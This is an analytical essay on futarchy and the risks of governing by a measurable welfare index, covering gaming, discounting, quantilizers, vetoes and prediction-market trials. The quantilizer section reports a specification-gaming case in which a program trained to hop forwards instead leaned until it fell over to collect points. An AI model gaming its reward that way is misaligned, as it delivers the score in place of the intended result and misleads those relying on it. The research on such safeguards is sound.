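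A government can also leave officials unsure what will count. In 1830 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they did not know which part the examiners would test. Bevan and Hood made a similar case for adding randomness to the assessment of English hospitals.

When the weights of an index are public, the institutions it measures can game it. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) gives the example of American law schools. After the magazine U.S. News published its ranking formula, some schools cut their number of full-time students to raise their median test score, or created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

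Ederer and colleagues study an employer who wants a reasonable amount of two tasks done, where only the employee knows which task is easier. If the employer uses a fixed and known formula that adds up the results of the two tasks, the employee may do only the easier one. Even offering a choice of several such formulas cannot get both employees who find the first task easier and those who find the second easier to work on both tasks. The employer can instead announce two formulas, each favouring a different task, and toss a coin after the work is done to decide which applies.

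An example shows why this can help. A local official has ten hours to divide between roads and parks. An hour on roads adds 1.2 points to the roads score, and an hour on parks adds 1 point to the parks score. After the official finishes the work, a coin toss decides which score counts.

| Hours on roads | Hours on parks | Result if roads count | Result if parks count | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
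| 10 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

An official who dislikes risk may well prefer a certain 5.5 points to an even chance of 12 or nothing, and will look after both roads and parks. One who cares only about the average will spend all ten hours on roads. Uncertainty therefore leads only officials who dislike risk to look after both, and they will want higher pay for bearing it.

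Whether this drawback is worth accepting depends on the circumstances. Ederer and colleagues prove that a known formula is better if the employer knows which task is easier, if the employee hardly minds risk, or if the employer doesn't much mind an uneven split. The coin toss is better if the employee only slightly prefers one task and the employer cares enough about balance, or if the employee is very averse to risk and the results measure effort accurately. In those cases, the employer can do almost as well as if it knew which task was easier.

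For a national index, drawing the weights at random in public at the end of the year would be safer than keeping them secret, since there would be nothing to leak. But voters might reasonably object to a government whose priorities depended on a lottery. The draw also wouldn't help with goods that the index omits under every set of weights.

In futarchy, uncertainty about the index's weights would not stop markets from approving bad bills. Speculators who hardly mind risk would value each bill by its average effect across the possible weights, as if the government had announced the average weights.

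## Safeguards in how far the index steers policy

Even a well-built index contains some error, so a government also has to decide how closely to follow it. It can discount high scores, search less thoroughly for the policy that scores highest, make some decisions without the index, or change the index once it goes wrong. Each of these safeguards gives up some real improvement to protect against error.

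### Discounting scores before comparing them

A government can treat each score as uncertain evidence and move it towards what is typical for policies of that kind. If such policies typically raise welfare by m, then

discounted score = m + k × (W − m)

where k is the fraction from the normal model, close to 1 for policies the index measures well and close to 0 for those it measures badly.

A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay about Smith and Winkler's result, gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labelled accurately. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest reads 60. Someone who picks the box with the highest label therefore gets five fewer coins than the accurately labelled box holds.

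Discounting can reverse this choice. Suppose boxes typically hold 45 coins, with a standard deviation of 5. Then k is about 0.27 for the nine unreliable labels, and the 60 shrinks to about 49. The accurate label has a k of 1, so its 50 doesn't change. But the result is sensitive to the assumed spread. With a standard deviation of 6, the 60 shrinks only to 50.3, and the unreliable box looks better again.

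If m and k are the same for every option, discounting doesn't change the ranking, because it multiplies every difference between scores by the same positive number. It therefore can't help a government choose between versions of a housing bill that the index measures equally well, but it can still show that the best version isn't worth its cost.

If m and k are right, picking the policy with the highest discounted score does not cause the same disappointment again, despite the objection in another comment that discounted scores are only new estimates. Each discounted score is then the average real gain among policies with that score, and choosing between policies by score adds no further information about them.

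*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) points out that getting the probabilities is the harder problem. Later GDP figures can't reveal the error in GDP itself, so a government needs an audit measure. In Kentucky, for example, fourth-grade maths scores rose just over a quarter as much on the national test as on the state test, which suggests a k of about 0.3 for gains on the state test. Few policy areas have even this much evidence.

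Technology companies face an easier version of the problem because they run many experiments and can see how widely the results vary. But Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that discounted estimates depend heavily on what one assumes a typical result to be, arguably even more so after picking a winner. They use a separate discount for each experiment to reduce this dependence.

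Estimates need less discounting when several options share the same error. Suppose two equally good bills each have an estimate that is equally likely to be 1 point too high or 1 point too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, and the higher estimate overstates the gain by 0.5 points on average. If both errors come from the same assumption about house prices, the estimates are either both too high or both too low, and the average overstatement is zero.

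Discounting matters most when a government compares policy areas that the index measures with different accuracy. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) notes that a pass mark on raw scores lets through too many candidates from the group with noisier scores, and that the ones it lets through are worse. Suppose the real gains from transport bills and from mental health bills both average zero with a standard deviation of 1, but the index's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for transport and 2 for mental health.

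| Pass mark | Transport bills passed | Their average real gain | Mental health bills passed | Their average real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score of 2 | 4% | 2.0 | 19% | 0.6 |
| Discounted score of 1 | 13% | 1.4 | 1% | 1.2 |

Discounting makes better use of the evidence, but it rejects many good mental health bills. About 16 percent of mental health bills would raise welfare by at least 1 point, but only 1 percent pass. A government that discounted scores for years without improving its measurements would neglect mental health only because it is hard to measure.

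Discounting also gives little protection against rare, enormous errors. The change to company law that added 40 points of pure error would still score about 32 after discounting with a k of 0.8, while the best of the other 9,999 proposals would score about 3.4.

### Picking at random from the best options

A government can protect itself from such a proposal by not always choosing the option with the highest score. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule of this kind for AI systems in 2015, called a quantilizer. It needs a trusted baseline, which is a set of options, each with a probability, such as the bills that a country's legislators would ordinarily draft. The quantilizer ranks these options by score and picks one at random from the top share q, keeping their relative probabilities.

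The rule limits expected harm even if nobody knows which options are harmful. Let p(a) be the baseline probability of option a. The top options have a total baseline probability of q, so the quantilizer multiplies each one's probability by 1/q to make the total 1, and gives every other option a probability of zero. No option therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the baseline. If h(a) is the harm from option a that the index misses, and h(a) is never negative, then

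expected harm ≤ Σ (p(a)/q) × h(a) = (1/q) × the baseline's expected harm

With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times the baseline's. Suppose legislators would ordinarily be equally likely to draft any of 1,000 bills, one of which would do 100 units of hidden harm. Picking a bill at random has an expected harm of 0.1. In the worst case, the harmful bill is among the 100 highest scorers, and the quantilizer picks it one time in 100, for an expected harm of 1. If the harmful bill has the highest score, a government that always enacts the top scorer suffers the full 100 units.

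The next table shows the results of applying the rule to the 10,000 proposals that include the change to company law. The last column shows them if this change also lowers real welfare by 50.

| Share (q) | Proposals in the draw | Chance of the company law | Expected real gain | Expected real gain if the law does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
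| 0.01 | 100 | 1% | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 10% | 2.7 | −2.3 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 100% | 0.0 | −50.0 |

If no proposal had an enormous error, enacting the highest-scoring proposal would bring a real gain of 3.4. A government that sets q at 0.01 gives up about 1 point of that gain to guard against such an error, and one that sets q at 0.1 gives up more than half. The best q depends on how bad the worst hidden harm might be, which the government doesn't know.

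According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), no other rule does better while limiting expected harm in this way. One alternative is to subtract a penalty from each policy's score for how unusual the policy is, then enact the policy with the highest remaining score. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that a rule of this kind still settles on a single policy. If there are so many policies that each has almost no baseline probability, nothing limits the harm that the chosen policy might do.

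Voters may dislike a government that chooses its laws at random. Drawing 100 proposals from the baseline and enacting the one with the highest score is less conspicuous and gives nearly the same protection. A proposal can win only if it is drawn, so its chance of being enacted is at most 100 times its chance under the baseline, the same limit as with q = 0.01. The expected real gain is about 2.2 instead of 2.4. A ministry that asks its usual advisers for a few dozen ideas and picks the best is already doing something similar.

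How well this safeguard works depends on the baseline. If ordinary bills already do 2 units of hidden harm on average, a limit of ten times that is worthless. Suppose 5 percent of ordinary bills exploit the gap in the index and score higher than the rest. With q = 0.1, they make up half the pool the government draws from, and with q = 0.05, they make up all of it. The government also can't use whatever people submit as its baseline, because a lobbyist could submit a thousand versions of the same bill.

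The limit weakens when a government uses the rule repeatedly. With q = 0.01, a parliament that passed 70 laws a year this way would have about an even chance of enacting the company law within the first year. The limit protects even less against laws that are harmful only in combination. If q = 0.1, a particular set of three laws can become up to 1,000 times as likely as under the baseline.

The guarantee also covers only harms that the index misses, not benefits it misses. Suppose some ordinary bills fund home care, which the index ignores, and so score low. The quantilizer never picks them, and people lose care they would have had under the baseline. Carey proves that if a policy's uncounted benefits could be unlimited, only following the baseline gives a useful guarantee.

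The experimental evidence on quantilizers is mixed. Carey trained programs on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards but earned points for leaning forwards, and the program that maximised the score leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than maximisers on all three tasks, but they clearly beat imitation of human players only with the hopping robot. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including the only one for which the theory offered a guarantee.

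### Thresholds and vetoes

Under Hanson's proposal, a bill would be approved only if betting markets "clearly" favoured it, so a slightly higher price would not be enough. Hanson suggests a test based on the gap between the price at which traders offer to buy and the higher price at which they offer to sell. The difference between the market's estimates with and without the bill would have to average at least twice that gap in each of two consecutive weeks.

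This test guards mainly against random movements in prices. A minimum score can also screen out errors in the index, but it rejects some good bills too. Suppose 1,000 unrelated bills have an average real gain of zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the index's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. If every bill with a positive score passes, 500 become law, about 74 of these make people worse off, and the total real gain is about 357. If a bill needs a score of at least 1, about 186 pass and only about 2 do harm, but the total real gain falls to about 239. Nearly all of the lost third would have come from small but worthwhile bills. The threshold also wouldn't stop a harmful bill whose score was too high by 40.

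Hanson proposes combining small bills. One stadium has no visible effect on national welfare, but a general policy for deciding on stadiums might have one. The market could approve a rule under which stadiums go ahead if traders expect them to raise a measure of regional welfare or make a profit. This recovers some of the lost improvement, but each narrower measure has its own errors. For example, a stadium can be profitable because it draws customers away from the next town.

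*Summary and Takeaways* (Lizka, 2021) also describes a milder scheme of Hanson's. The legislature passes bills as it does now, and the market can only block those that would clearly lower measured welfare. A bill that merely inflates the index can't become law on its score alone, because a majority of legislators must also vote for it. Lizka worries that full futarchy would remove common-sense barriers like this.

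A veto has two drawbacks. The country loses good policies that speculators would have approved but legislators won't pass, and Hanson proposed futarchy largely to get such policies enacted. The market also blocks bills that help people but lower the index, such as a shorter working week when the index is GDP. Legislators could get around this by adding a childcare subsidy to the bill to bring GDP back up, so even a veto can encourage policies that exploit the gap between the index and real welfare.

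### Limits that no score can override

For rights and freedoms, Hanson suggests giving violations a large negative weight in the index, and possibly also letting courts reject policies that violate stated rights. The difference matters a great deal when the index can be badly wrong. If a violation lowers a policy's score by 10 points but the index overrates the policy by 40, the policy still passes easily. A court applying a fixed rule can reject it whatever its score.

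Fixed limits also work well for goods that the index omits. When the ministry divided £100 million between hospitals and home care to maximise life expectancy, real welfare was 10.0, although 14.1 was possible. If the law required it to spend at least £30 million on home care, it would spend exactly that, and real welfare would be 13.8. The minimum doesn't need to be accurate, since even a minimum of £80 million, which is far too high, would result in real welfare of 13.4.

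That robustness comes from assuming that each extra million does less good than the one before. A strict pollution limit can block a factory that would bring large benefits and make the air only slightly dirtier. A ministry that cares only about the index also tends to spend no more than the legal minimum. Limits cannot protect a good that nobody thought to include. Where officials report the readings themselves, as they did in Chinese cities, they can falsify them to meet a legal limit as easily as to meet a target.

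### Trials that end automatically

Hanson suggests that supporters of an unpopular idea might first try it on a small scale. A government could require such a trial for any policy with an unusually high score and let the trial law expire unless legislators renew it.

Suppose a policy will either raise real welfare by 2 points a year or lower it by 10, and two years are enough to find out which. Over those two years, introducing it nationwide would bring a gain of 4 points or a loss of 20, while a trial covering 5 percent of the population would bring a gain of 0.2 or a loss of 1. If the government can cancel the policy after two years in either case, the trial is better when the chance of harm is above one in six. Below that, the expected gain lost by delaying the nationwide policy is larger than the expected harm avoided.

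Officials must judge the trial by an audit measure, because the error that made the policy look good on the index will make the trial look good on it too. Some errors don't show up in a small trial. A town that cuts home care can rely on services in the next town, but a whole country can't. An expiry date helps because supporters have to make their case again, although firms that profited from the trial will have money and a reason to lobby for renewal.

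### Changing the index after it fails

A legislature that sees people getting worse off while the index rises can correct the index. This works best when the damage appears quickly and the government can undo it. A subsidy for pointless work can end next year, but a better target could not restore the sight that patients in Bristol lost while waiting for follow-up appointments. Somebody also has to notice the harm by other means, because the index leaves it out.

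Hanson recognises that a vote to fix the definition may come too late, and proposes a second market as a safeguard. Traders would bet on welfare as legislators will define it in, say, a year. If prices in that market clearly indicated that a bill would lower welfare under the future definition, the bill would fail. Someone who spotted a flaw in the index could therefore make money by betting that legislators would soon fix it.

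This safeguard is weakest against the largest errors. Take the building programme that lowers real welfare by 1 point but raises the index by 4, because it adds 5 to the error. If traders think that legislators will remove this error within a year with probability r, the programme's expected effect on the future index is

4 × (1 − r) − 1 × r = 4 − 5r

This is negative only if r is above 0.8, so the veto works only if traders are more than 80 percent sure of the correction. If the programme added 40 to the error instead, they would have to be more than 97.5 percent sure. Hanson notes that the second market also has the drawback of giving more power to representatives who privately know how the definition is likely to change.

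Correcting the index more often closes gaps sooner but makes lobbying more attractive. A construction company can gain more from persuading legislators to give roads more weight in the index than from winning approval for one road, because the extra weight helps it each time a road bill comes up. Governments also have a reason to drop components that make them look bad. Frequent changes discourage long-term policies too, because nobody can be confident that the index will still count a new forest by the time it has grown.

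A legislature could let changes take effect only after the next election, so that those who vote for a change are less sure of benefiting from it. But speculators and officials could then exploit a known gap for several more years. Hanson's second market would help, since a correction that legislators had already passed would be almost certain, provided it took effect within the year.

### Betting on later judgements

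The legal scholar Michael Abramowicz would do without a formula. Hanson, in *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy*, quotes the proposal and argues against it.

 

Under this system, which Abramowicz calls predictocracy, markets decide which bills become law by predicting whether legislators will later approve of them. The legislators' votes settle the bets but have no direct effect on policy.

Later evaluators can consider things that no index measures. If they were shown the change to company law, they could see that the extra income went to shareholders abroad and vote against the change, so traders would have no reason to back it. They can also judge a small bill directly, even if its effect on national welfare is too small to detect.

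But markets would then favour whatever impresses the evaluators. Here W is the later verdict and e is the evaluators' misjudgement. Hanson argues that voters' illusions distort their view of past policies nearly as much as their view of future ones, and that legislators would pander to those illusions when they voted. If most voters wrongly believe that import quotas make the country richer, a market in later verdicts may keep the quotas, even if every trader knows the belief is false. The country gives up policies that work but never become popular. In futarchy, traders would estimate the quotas' effects, and voters' beliefs about those effects would matter much less.

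Abramowicz replied that futarchy adds the danger that legislators will define welfare badly, and that it isn't obvious in advance which errors would be worse. In a final response, Hanson argued that judgements about individual cases contain errors too. When such judgements are very noisy, a simple rule fitted to many of them can be closer to people's real values than the judgements themselves, much as a smooth curve can be more accurate than the scattered points it is fitted to.

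This is a good argument against relying on a single verdict, but a weaker one against betting on verdicts. If traders don't know which legislator will judge a bill, the price already averages over all of them, and much of the random error cancels before the bill passes or fails. The remaining errors are those most legislators share, and an index that the same legislators design may contain some of them too.

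Waiting longer to judge a policy gives harm more time to appear, but it also ties up traders' money for longer, which makes prices less accurate. Evaluators may credit a policy with improvements that would have happened anyway. Hanson and Abramowicz agree that a country could combine the two systems, with either one authorising the other to make particular decisions. Hanson would want the most accurate method for the biggest decisions, even if it was slow and expensive, and would accept a quicker, less accurate one for the rest.

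## Whether policy does better with an explicit index or without one

A government could try to avoid these problems by having no official index. Legislators would weigh income, health and leisure case by case, so there would be no official number to inflate. Hanson argues that this would not help much, because governments already follow crude measures and unaided judgement goes wrong too. Critics of futarchy answer that a written index removes protections that messier forms of government have.

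### How firms live with crude measures

Employers have long rewarded chief executives, salespeople and teachers for measured performance. Hanson admits that the measures always differ from real performance, but thinks the resulting problems often seem manageable.

One way to manage the problems with crude measures is to rely on them less. Hanson accepts that paying teachers a flat salary can be better than paying them for test scores when other important results of teaching are hard to measure. This is a reason to give a crude index little weight, whereas futarchy would choose policies by their predicted effect on the index.

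Firms also have a better measure of success than countries do. In the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *Systems of governance built on prediction markets* (2023), Hanson introduces the idea with a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. Traders bet on what the share price will be if the executive stays and what it will be if the executive leaves. Shareholders mostly want a high share price, so for them W is close to V. Hanson concedes that a nation has no such price, though the price of citizenship might serve if people could buy and sell it. Without such a price, legislators have to construct an index.

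If a firm loses money by rewarding the wrong thing, its owners can also see the loss in the accounts, whereas a country that follows a bad index sees its official figures improve. The argument from firms is therefore strongest where people can detect a measure's failures by some other means, and the mixed record of targets in schools and hospitals is consistent with this.

### Taking advice from a statistic and obeying it

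According to Hanson, people who recommend policies because statistical studies suggest they will raise GDP should be willing to accept similar advice from a market. This is a fair challenge, because if a study finds that a childcare subsidy raises GDP, advice based on it contains the same error as the market price.

But a minister who reads the study can notice that the subsidy only pays parents to look after each other's children, and reject it. In futarchy, the market price determines whether a policy is adopted. Hanson would also greatly increase optimisation pressure by paying people to find policies that score well. In the interview, he suggests auctioning two slots a day for new bills and giving whoever proposes a successful bill perhaps 5 percent of its estimated value. If the index were GDP, a British childcare scheme that added £54 billion a year could earn its inventor £2.7 billion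 for the first year alone.

The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, asked what would stop people from adding self-serving clauses to good bills. Hanson answered that a rival could propose the same bill without the clause. That works if the clause lowers the index, as a tax paid to the bill's author would, but not if it raises the index without helping anyone, because the rival bill would then score lower and the market would reject it.

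Betting also gives more people a reason to tamper with the figures. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) argues that large bets on a measure create strong incentives to corrupt it. Servan-Schreiber's *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (2026) defends prediction markets in general, but lists manipulated temperature readings and threats to journalists among the recent scandals around the betting platforms Kalshi and Polymarket. Policymakers who only consult a statistic do not create a crowd of traders with money at stake. Hanson is right that any use of crude statistics carries this risk, but the risk grows with how much depends on them.

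### Votes as a crude measure

The policy writer Sunil Suri objected that futarchy would put Goodhart's law at the centre of government. In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, Hanson replies that it is already there. He argues that elections reward politicians for winning votes, that people try to game this, and that every system needs some measure to decide who wins. Hanson adds in the interview that the important question is whether futarchy would be easier to game than the alternatives.

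If votes serve as W, a politician can raise W by making people better off or by exploiting their mistaken beliefs. The harm from exploiting those beliefs depends on whether the mistakes cancel out. Suppose 100,000 people vote. A tenth of them know which candidate would govern better and vote accordingly, while the other 90,000 vote at random. The better candidate gets about 55,000 votes and is practically certain to win. But if a shared belief leads 56 percent of the uninformed voters to choose the worse candidate, that candidate wins with about 50,400 votes. Elections, like an index, therefore fail when errors run in a consistent direction.

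The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Hanson cites research suggesting that a few informed citizens can decide an election if the others abstain, learn from opinion polls, or trust parties and news media that rely on the informed. But Hanson also notes that the public holds many opinions that it apparently knows experts disagree with. If the experts are right, these opinions are mistakes that won't cancel out.

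Unlike an index, votes can reflect concerns that nobody specified in advance. If a government raised GDP by paying parents to look after each other's children, voters could punish it for wasting their time without first changing the definition of GDP. But general elections come only every few years and cover hundreds of decisions at once, so many small abuses go unpunished. Under futarchy, voters could still punish representatives for leaving a gap in the index, but they would lose most of their influence over individual bills.

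### Fitting a rule to noisy judgements

Hanson also argues that consistent decisions require a single measure. Suppose a transport department spends £4 million for each death it prevents, while the health service turns down treatments that would prevent a death for £1 million. Moving £4 million from transport to health would prevent four deaths instead of one. Officials who never state what they will pay to prevent a death can easily miss this.

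The argument from consistency is weaker than it sounds, though. Decision theory shows that consistent choices can be described as maximising some single quantity, but not that anyone can write that quantity down. A government that maximised GDP in every decision would be consistent but still neglect leisure.

A better argument for an explicit index is the one Hanson made against Abramowicz, that a simple rule fitted to many noisy judgements can be more accurate than the judgements themselves. Suppose judges assess the welfare effects of n policies, and each assessment has an independent random error with standard deviation s. Statisticians then fit an index with k weights to these assessments. The index's average squared error on similar policies is roughly

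m² + s² × k/n

where m is the typical size of the error that would remain even with the best possible weights, because the index leaves things out. A fresh judgement has an average squared error of s².

With 100 judged policies, five weights, s = 2 and m = 1, the index's average squared error is 1.2 and a judgement's is 4. Although the index omits things the judges consider, it is much more accurate because it averages out their random mistakes. If s is 1 instead, the index's error is 1.05 and a judgement's is 1, so the judges are slightly more accurate.

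Fitting an index to judges' assessments doesn't remove mistakes that the judges share. If they all undervalue harm to future generations, so will the index. The index is also reliable only for policies like those the judges assessed. Once people write bills in order to score well, the new bills will differ from the old ones in ways that the index measures badly. A noisy judge makes larger errors than the index, but nobody can predict their direction, whereas anyone can study a published index and work out where it errs.

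### The loss of common-sense checks

Lizka's *Issues with Futarchy* argues that a bill is unlikely to be very harmful if it has to get past many different institutions, because one of them would probably have noticed the problem and objected. If a single market can pass a bill, no other institution has to check it.

Suppose a bill needs the approval of three bodies, each of which independently spots 80 percent of harmful bills. Only 0.8 percent of harmful bills get past all three, compared with 20 percent if a single body decides. But if each body also wrongly blocks 20 percent of good bills, only 51 percent of good bills pass. Lizka emphasises the harm that such checks prevent, while Hanson emphasises the good policies that never pass.

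A similar problem has come up in blockchain organisations that judge proposals by the price of their own token, a tradable digital asset. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways to make the token trade at a higher price if a proposal passes, without creating matching value for its holders. It concludes that a robust system still needs people to review proposals.

Lizka also considers the reply that having no explicit measure might be even worse, and rejects it with a thought experiment in which American colleges care only about their place in an official ranking. The ranking is based on a weighted list of good qualities such as selectivity, staff numbers and gyms. Lizka expects colleges to pay people to apply, hire random people to teach one small class each, and build terrible gyms. Selectivity would be especially cheap to fake. A college that admits 1,000 of 5,000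 applicants could halve its admission rate for $250,000 by paying another 5,000 people $50 each to apply and be rejected.

The committee could keep replacing the measures with ones that are harder to game. But a college ranked by its graduation rate might let everyone graduate, and one ranked by graduates' earnings might close every department except engineering and computer science. Lizka makes the general point that the harder a measure is to manipulate, the more it tends to miss of what people care about.

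The thought experiment is somewhat unfair to Hanson, because it removes every other motive the colleges have and never asks how well they would do without a ranking. But a milder version has happened to American law schools, which had plenty of other motives. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes the case, drawing on research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before U.S. News began to rank the schools, some concentrated on legal research and others on serving disadvantaged people nearby. Schools that kept to such a mission fell in the ranking, then lost donations and applicants. Most eventually gave up their original missions and worked on their rank. This comparison over time can't show how much of the change the ranking caused, or whether students ended up worse off, but it does show that Lizka's worry doesn't depend on colleges having a single motive.

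### Whether values and beliefs can be separated

In *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?* (2007), the economist Tyler Cowen doubts that values and beliefs separate as easily as futarchy requires, and accuses Hanson of "seeking a false precision".

Prison sentences illustrate the difficulty. Some people want longer sentences because they think criminals deserve them, which is a value, and others because they think longer sentences deter crime, which is a belief. Many people hold both views and couldn't say how much each matters to them. If their representatives add sentence length to the index, a mistaken belief about deterrence becomes part of the official definition of welfare. Traders who know that longer sentences don't deter crime can't correct the mistake, because the index rises with sentence length whether or not crime falls.

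Cowen also stresses that democracy lets people express themselves and helps maintain morale and cohesion. If people value taking part in decisions, futarchy could lower V even while it chose better policies. But Hanson could reply that voters would still decide the goals.

Hanson thinks futarchy's biggest weakness is that it makes hypocrisy harder. Voters may like a mayor who promises to get rid of prostitution without wanting the mayor to do much about it. If the index gave that promise a large weight, markets would favour draconian enforcement. Clearer Thinking's interview presents this mainly as a reason people might reject futarchy. The same problem also causes measurement error, because an index built from the values people profess can give a high score to policies that few of them want.

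Nguyen worries instead that people will stop noticing the error. Value capture happens when people or groups whose values are rich or still unformed adopt a simplified version from outside and let it dominate their decisions without adapting it. Nguyen gives the example of friends who bought step counters to get fit and then refused to go to the opera because it didn't involve enough walking.

Large institutions need simple measures partly because they can check them from a distance. The hide, an old English unit of land, illustrates this. It was the amount of land that could support an average family, so it covered more acres in the hills than in a fertile valley. Suppose a family needs 30 acres in the valley and 120 in the hills. If a king gives each soldier one hide, the grants are fair, but he needs local people to tell him how many acres that is in each place. He could check grants of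 60 acres each from the capital, but soldiers in the valley would get twice what they need and those in the hills would get half.

Nguyen accepts some uses of simple measures. Someone can count steps for a few months, ask whether this has made them healthier and happier, and stop if it hasn't. The national equivalent would be Hanson's proposal that representatives test each change to the index against choices they can judge for themselves. That test works only while the representatives keep a view of welfare that doesn't come from the index.

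The Human Development Index (HDI) suggests that publishing an index creates pressure to optimise it even if officials describe it as merely informative. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites, the HDI's creators warned clearly that it was a gross oversimplification, but governments became very keen to improve their rank even though no reward depended on it. Hanson could cite this as evidence that crude indices steer policy even without futarchy.

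Whether value capture lowers welfare depends on what welfare is. If people come to want only what the index counts, a simple desire theory implies that the index has become more accurate. An objective-list theorist would say that people have lost something valuable and no longer miss it.

### The Optimism trial

In 2025 the blockchain network Optimism compared two ways of choosing which software projects should receive grants: betting markets and its Grants Council, the committee that normally advises on them. Forecasters and the council each chose five projects from the same list of 22, and each chosen project received 100,000 OP, the network's own token. Optimism measured success by the rise in the dollar value of a project's deposits over the 84 days from 20 March to 12 June. Deposits are digital assets that users place with a project on any network in the Superchain, Optimism's name for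 a group of connected networks.

The forecasters traded with play money, and the best could win OP tokens. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 people took part, not counting 4,122 suspected bots that the organisers removed. The forecasters and the council each chose five projects. Both chose Rocket Pool and SuperForm, so they differed on only three projects each. Deposits in the forecasters' five grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's five.

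Most of this difference came from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The forecasters picked the two projects whose deposits grew most, but they also picked the worst performer that either group chose. Each group made only three picks that the other did not, so luck could easily explain the result.

The forecasters predicted amounts very poorly. They expected their five projects to gain about $239 million in total, but a reply to Optimism's report puts the actual gain at about $31 million. Optimism suggests that people inflated their predictions because they had no money to lose, and that some may have wanted to steer grants to particular projects. The lack of money at stake may not be the main reason, since Servan-Schreiber argues from an experiment more than 20 years ago that prediction markets can work without real money.

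Optimism also asked forecasters a different question from the one in Hanson's proposal. They estimated how much each project's deposits would grow if it received a grant, and the five projects with the highest estimates won grants. Suppose one project's deposits would grow by $50 million with a grant and $49 million without, while another's would grow by $10 million with a grant and $2 million without. Optimism's rule favours the first project, although a grant would add only $1 million to its deposits and $8 million to the second's. Hanson's design would favour the second, because it compares each project's estimated growth with and without a grant.

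Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* later tried to estimate what the grants had achieved. The projects ranked fifth and sixth by the forecasters had almost the same score, but only the fifth received a grant, so projects on either side of the cut-off should be roughly comparable. Deposits seemed to rise more in the funded projects, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysts allowed for each project's earlier growth. The study covered only 5 funded projects and 17 others, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

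In *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, a representative of the council complains that most of the apparent success came from token prices. Deposits in Balancer & Beets fell when measured in ether, a major digital currency. Suppose users have deposited 10,000 ether worth $2,000 each, or $20 million. If they withdraw a tenth of it while the price rises to $2,600, the remaining 9,000 ether are worth $23.4 million. The official measure rises by $3.4 million even though users have taken money out.

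The measure could also miss real success. Rocket Pool issues a token that people can deposit with other projects, but the official figure counted only deposits in Rocket Pool itself. Forecasters ranked Rocket Pool first and the council ranked it second, but its score stayed at zero. One participant on Optimism's forum defended measuring deposits because they matched the organisation's stated goal for the season. That goal gives Optimism a reason to care about deposits, but it does not show that more deposits made the network more useful.

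The council's representatives also said they had received little information about how projects would use the money, which made them a poor comparison group. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its usual application process.

Even with a fairer comparison and perfect forecasts, the trial would have tested only how well people predict W. Nobody measured V separately, so a project that attracted useful new business and one whose tokens happened to rise in price counted as equally successful. The result is mildly encouraging about forecasters' ability to pick projects but provides almost no evidence about Hanson's measurement problem.

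### Later trials

The Uniswap Foundation, which supports a large cryptocurrency exchange, ran a follow-up with real money in July 2025. *Case Study* (Geer, 2025) reports that 29 forecasters traded more than $70,000 over five days. Four lending services competed for a $100,000 grant, which went to the one with the largest gap between its expected deposits with and without the money. This rule was closer to Hanson's design than Optimism's was. The winner, Morpho, averaged $207 million in deposits over 30 days, 11.8 percent more than forecast.

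That is much more accurate than Optimism's forecasters were, but it is one forecast about one service. Nobody can observe what Morpho would have done without the grant, so half of the comparison behind the grant remains untested. Geer also says that insiders had more influence than the foundation had expected.

The foundation again measured success in dollars. Its *About the Conditional Funding Markets (CFM) category* explains that the total included borrowed funds. Suppose someone deposits $100, borrows $80 against it and deposits that too. The measure rises by $180, although only $100 is new money. If people kept doing this, each time borrowing 80 percent of their latest deposit, the total would approach $500. Borrowers may have increased Britain's sterling M3 in much the same way in the early 1970s. Geer doesn't report that anyone redeposited borrowed money with Morpho, but a larger prize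 would make it more tempting. The foundation announced a second round with two grants of $400,000.

Other organisations have since tried decision markets. Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* (2026) reports that by October 2026 such markets governed $50.5 million across 22 decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members usually vote on proposals with tokens. In February 2026 members of one of these, GnosisDAO, approved a nine-month pilot in which markets give advisory estimates of how each proposal would affect the price of the DAO's token. Under *GIP-145*, by kas.eth, the organisers will check the estimates mainly by comparing them with the token's actual price a day after each decision. Token holders presumably care a lot about that price, so the gap between W and V is smaller than it would be for a nation, but comparing prices does not measure that gap.

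*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that a handful of people may set the values behind such a decision, even if members approve it in a routine vote. Kleros, an online arbitration service, has tested markets that need no index, in the spirit of Abramowicz's proposal. Its report, *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste*, describes 16 real-money markets on how one person, Clément, would rate films. The organisers settled five of them against his actual ratings. Films suit this method unusually well because Clément knows best which ones he likes, whereas legislators have no such authority over whether a law has made the country better off.

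### What the two sides disagree about

Hanson and the critics accept that both an index and people's judgement contain errors. They disagree about which does more harm once people start to exploit it.

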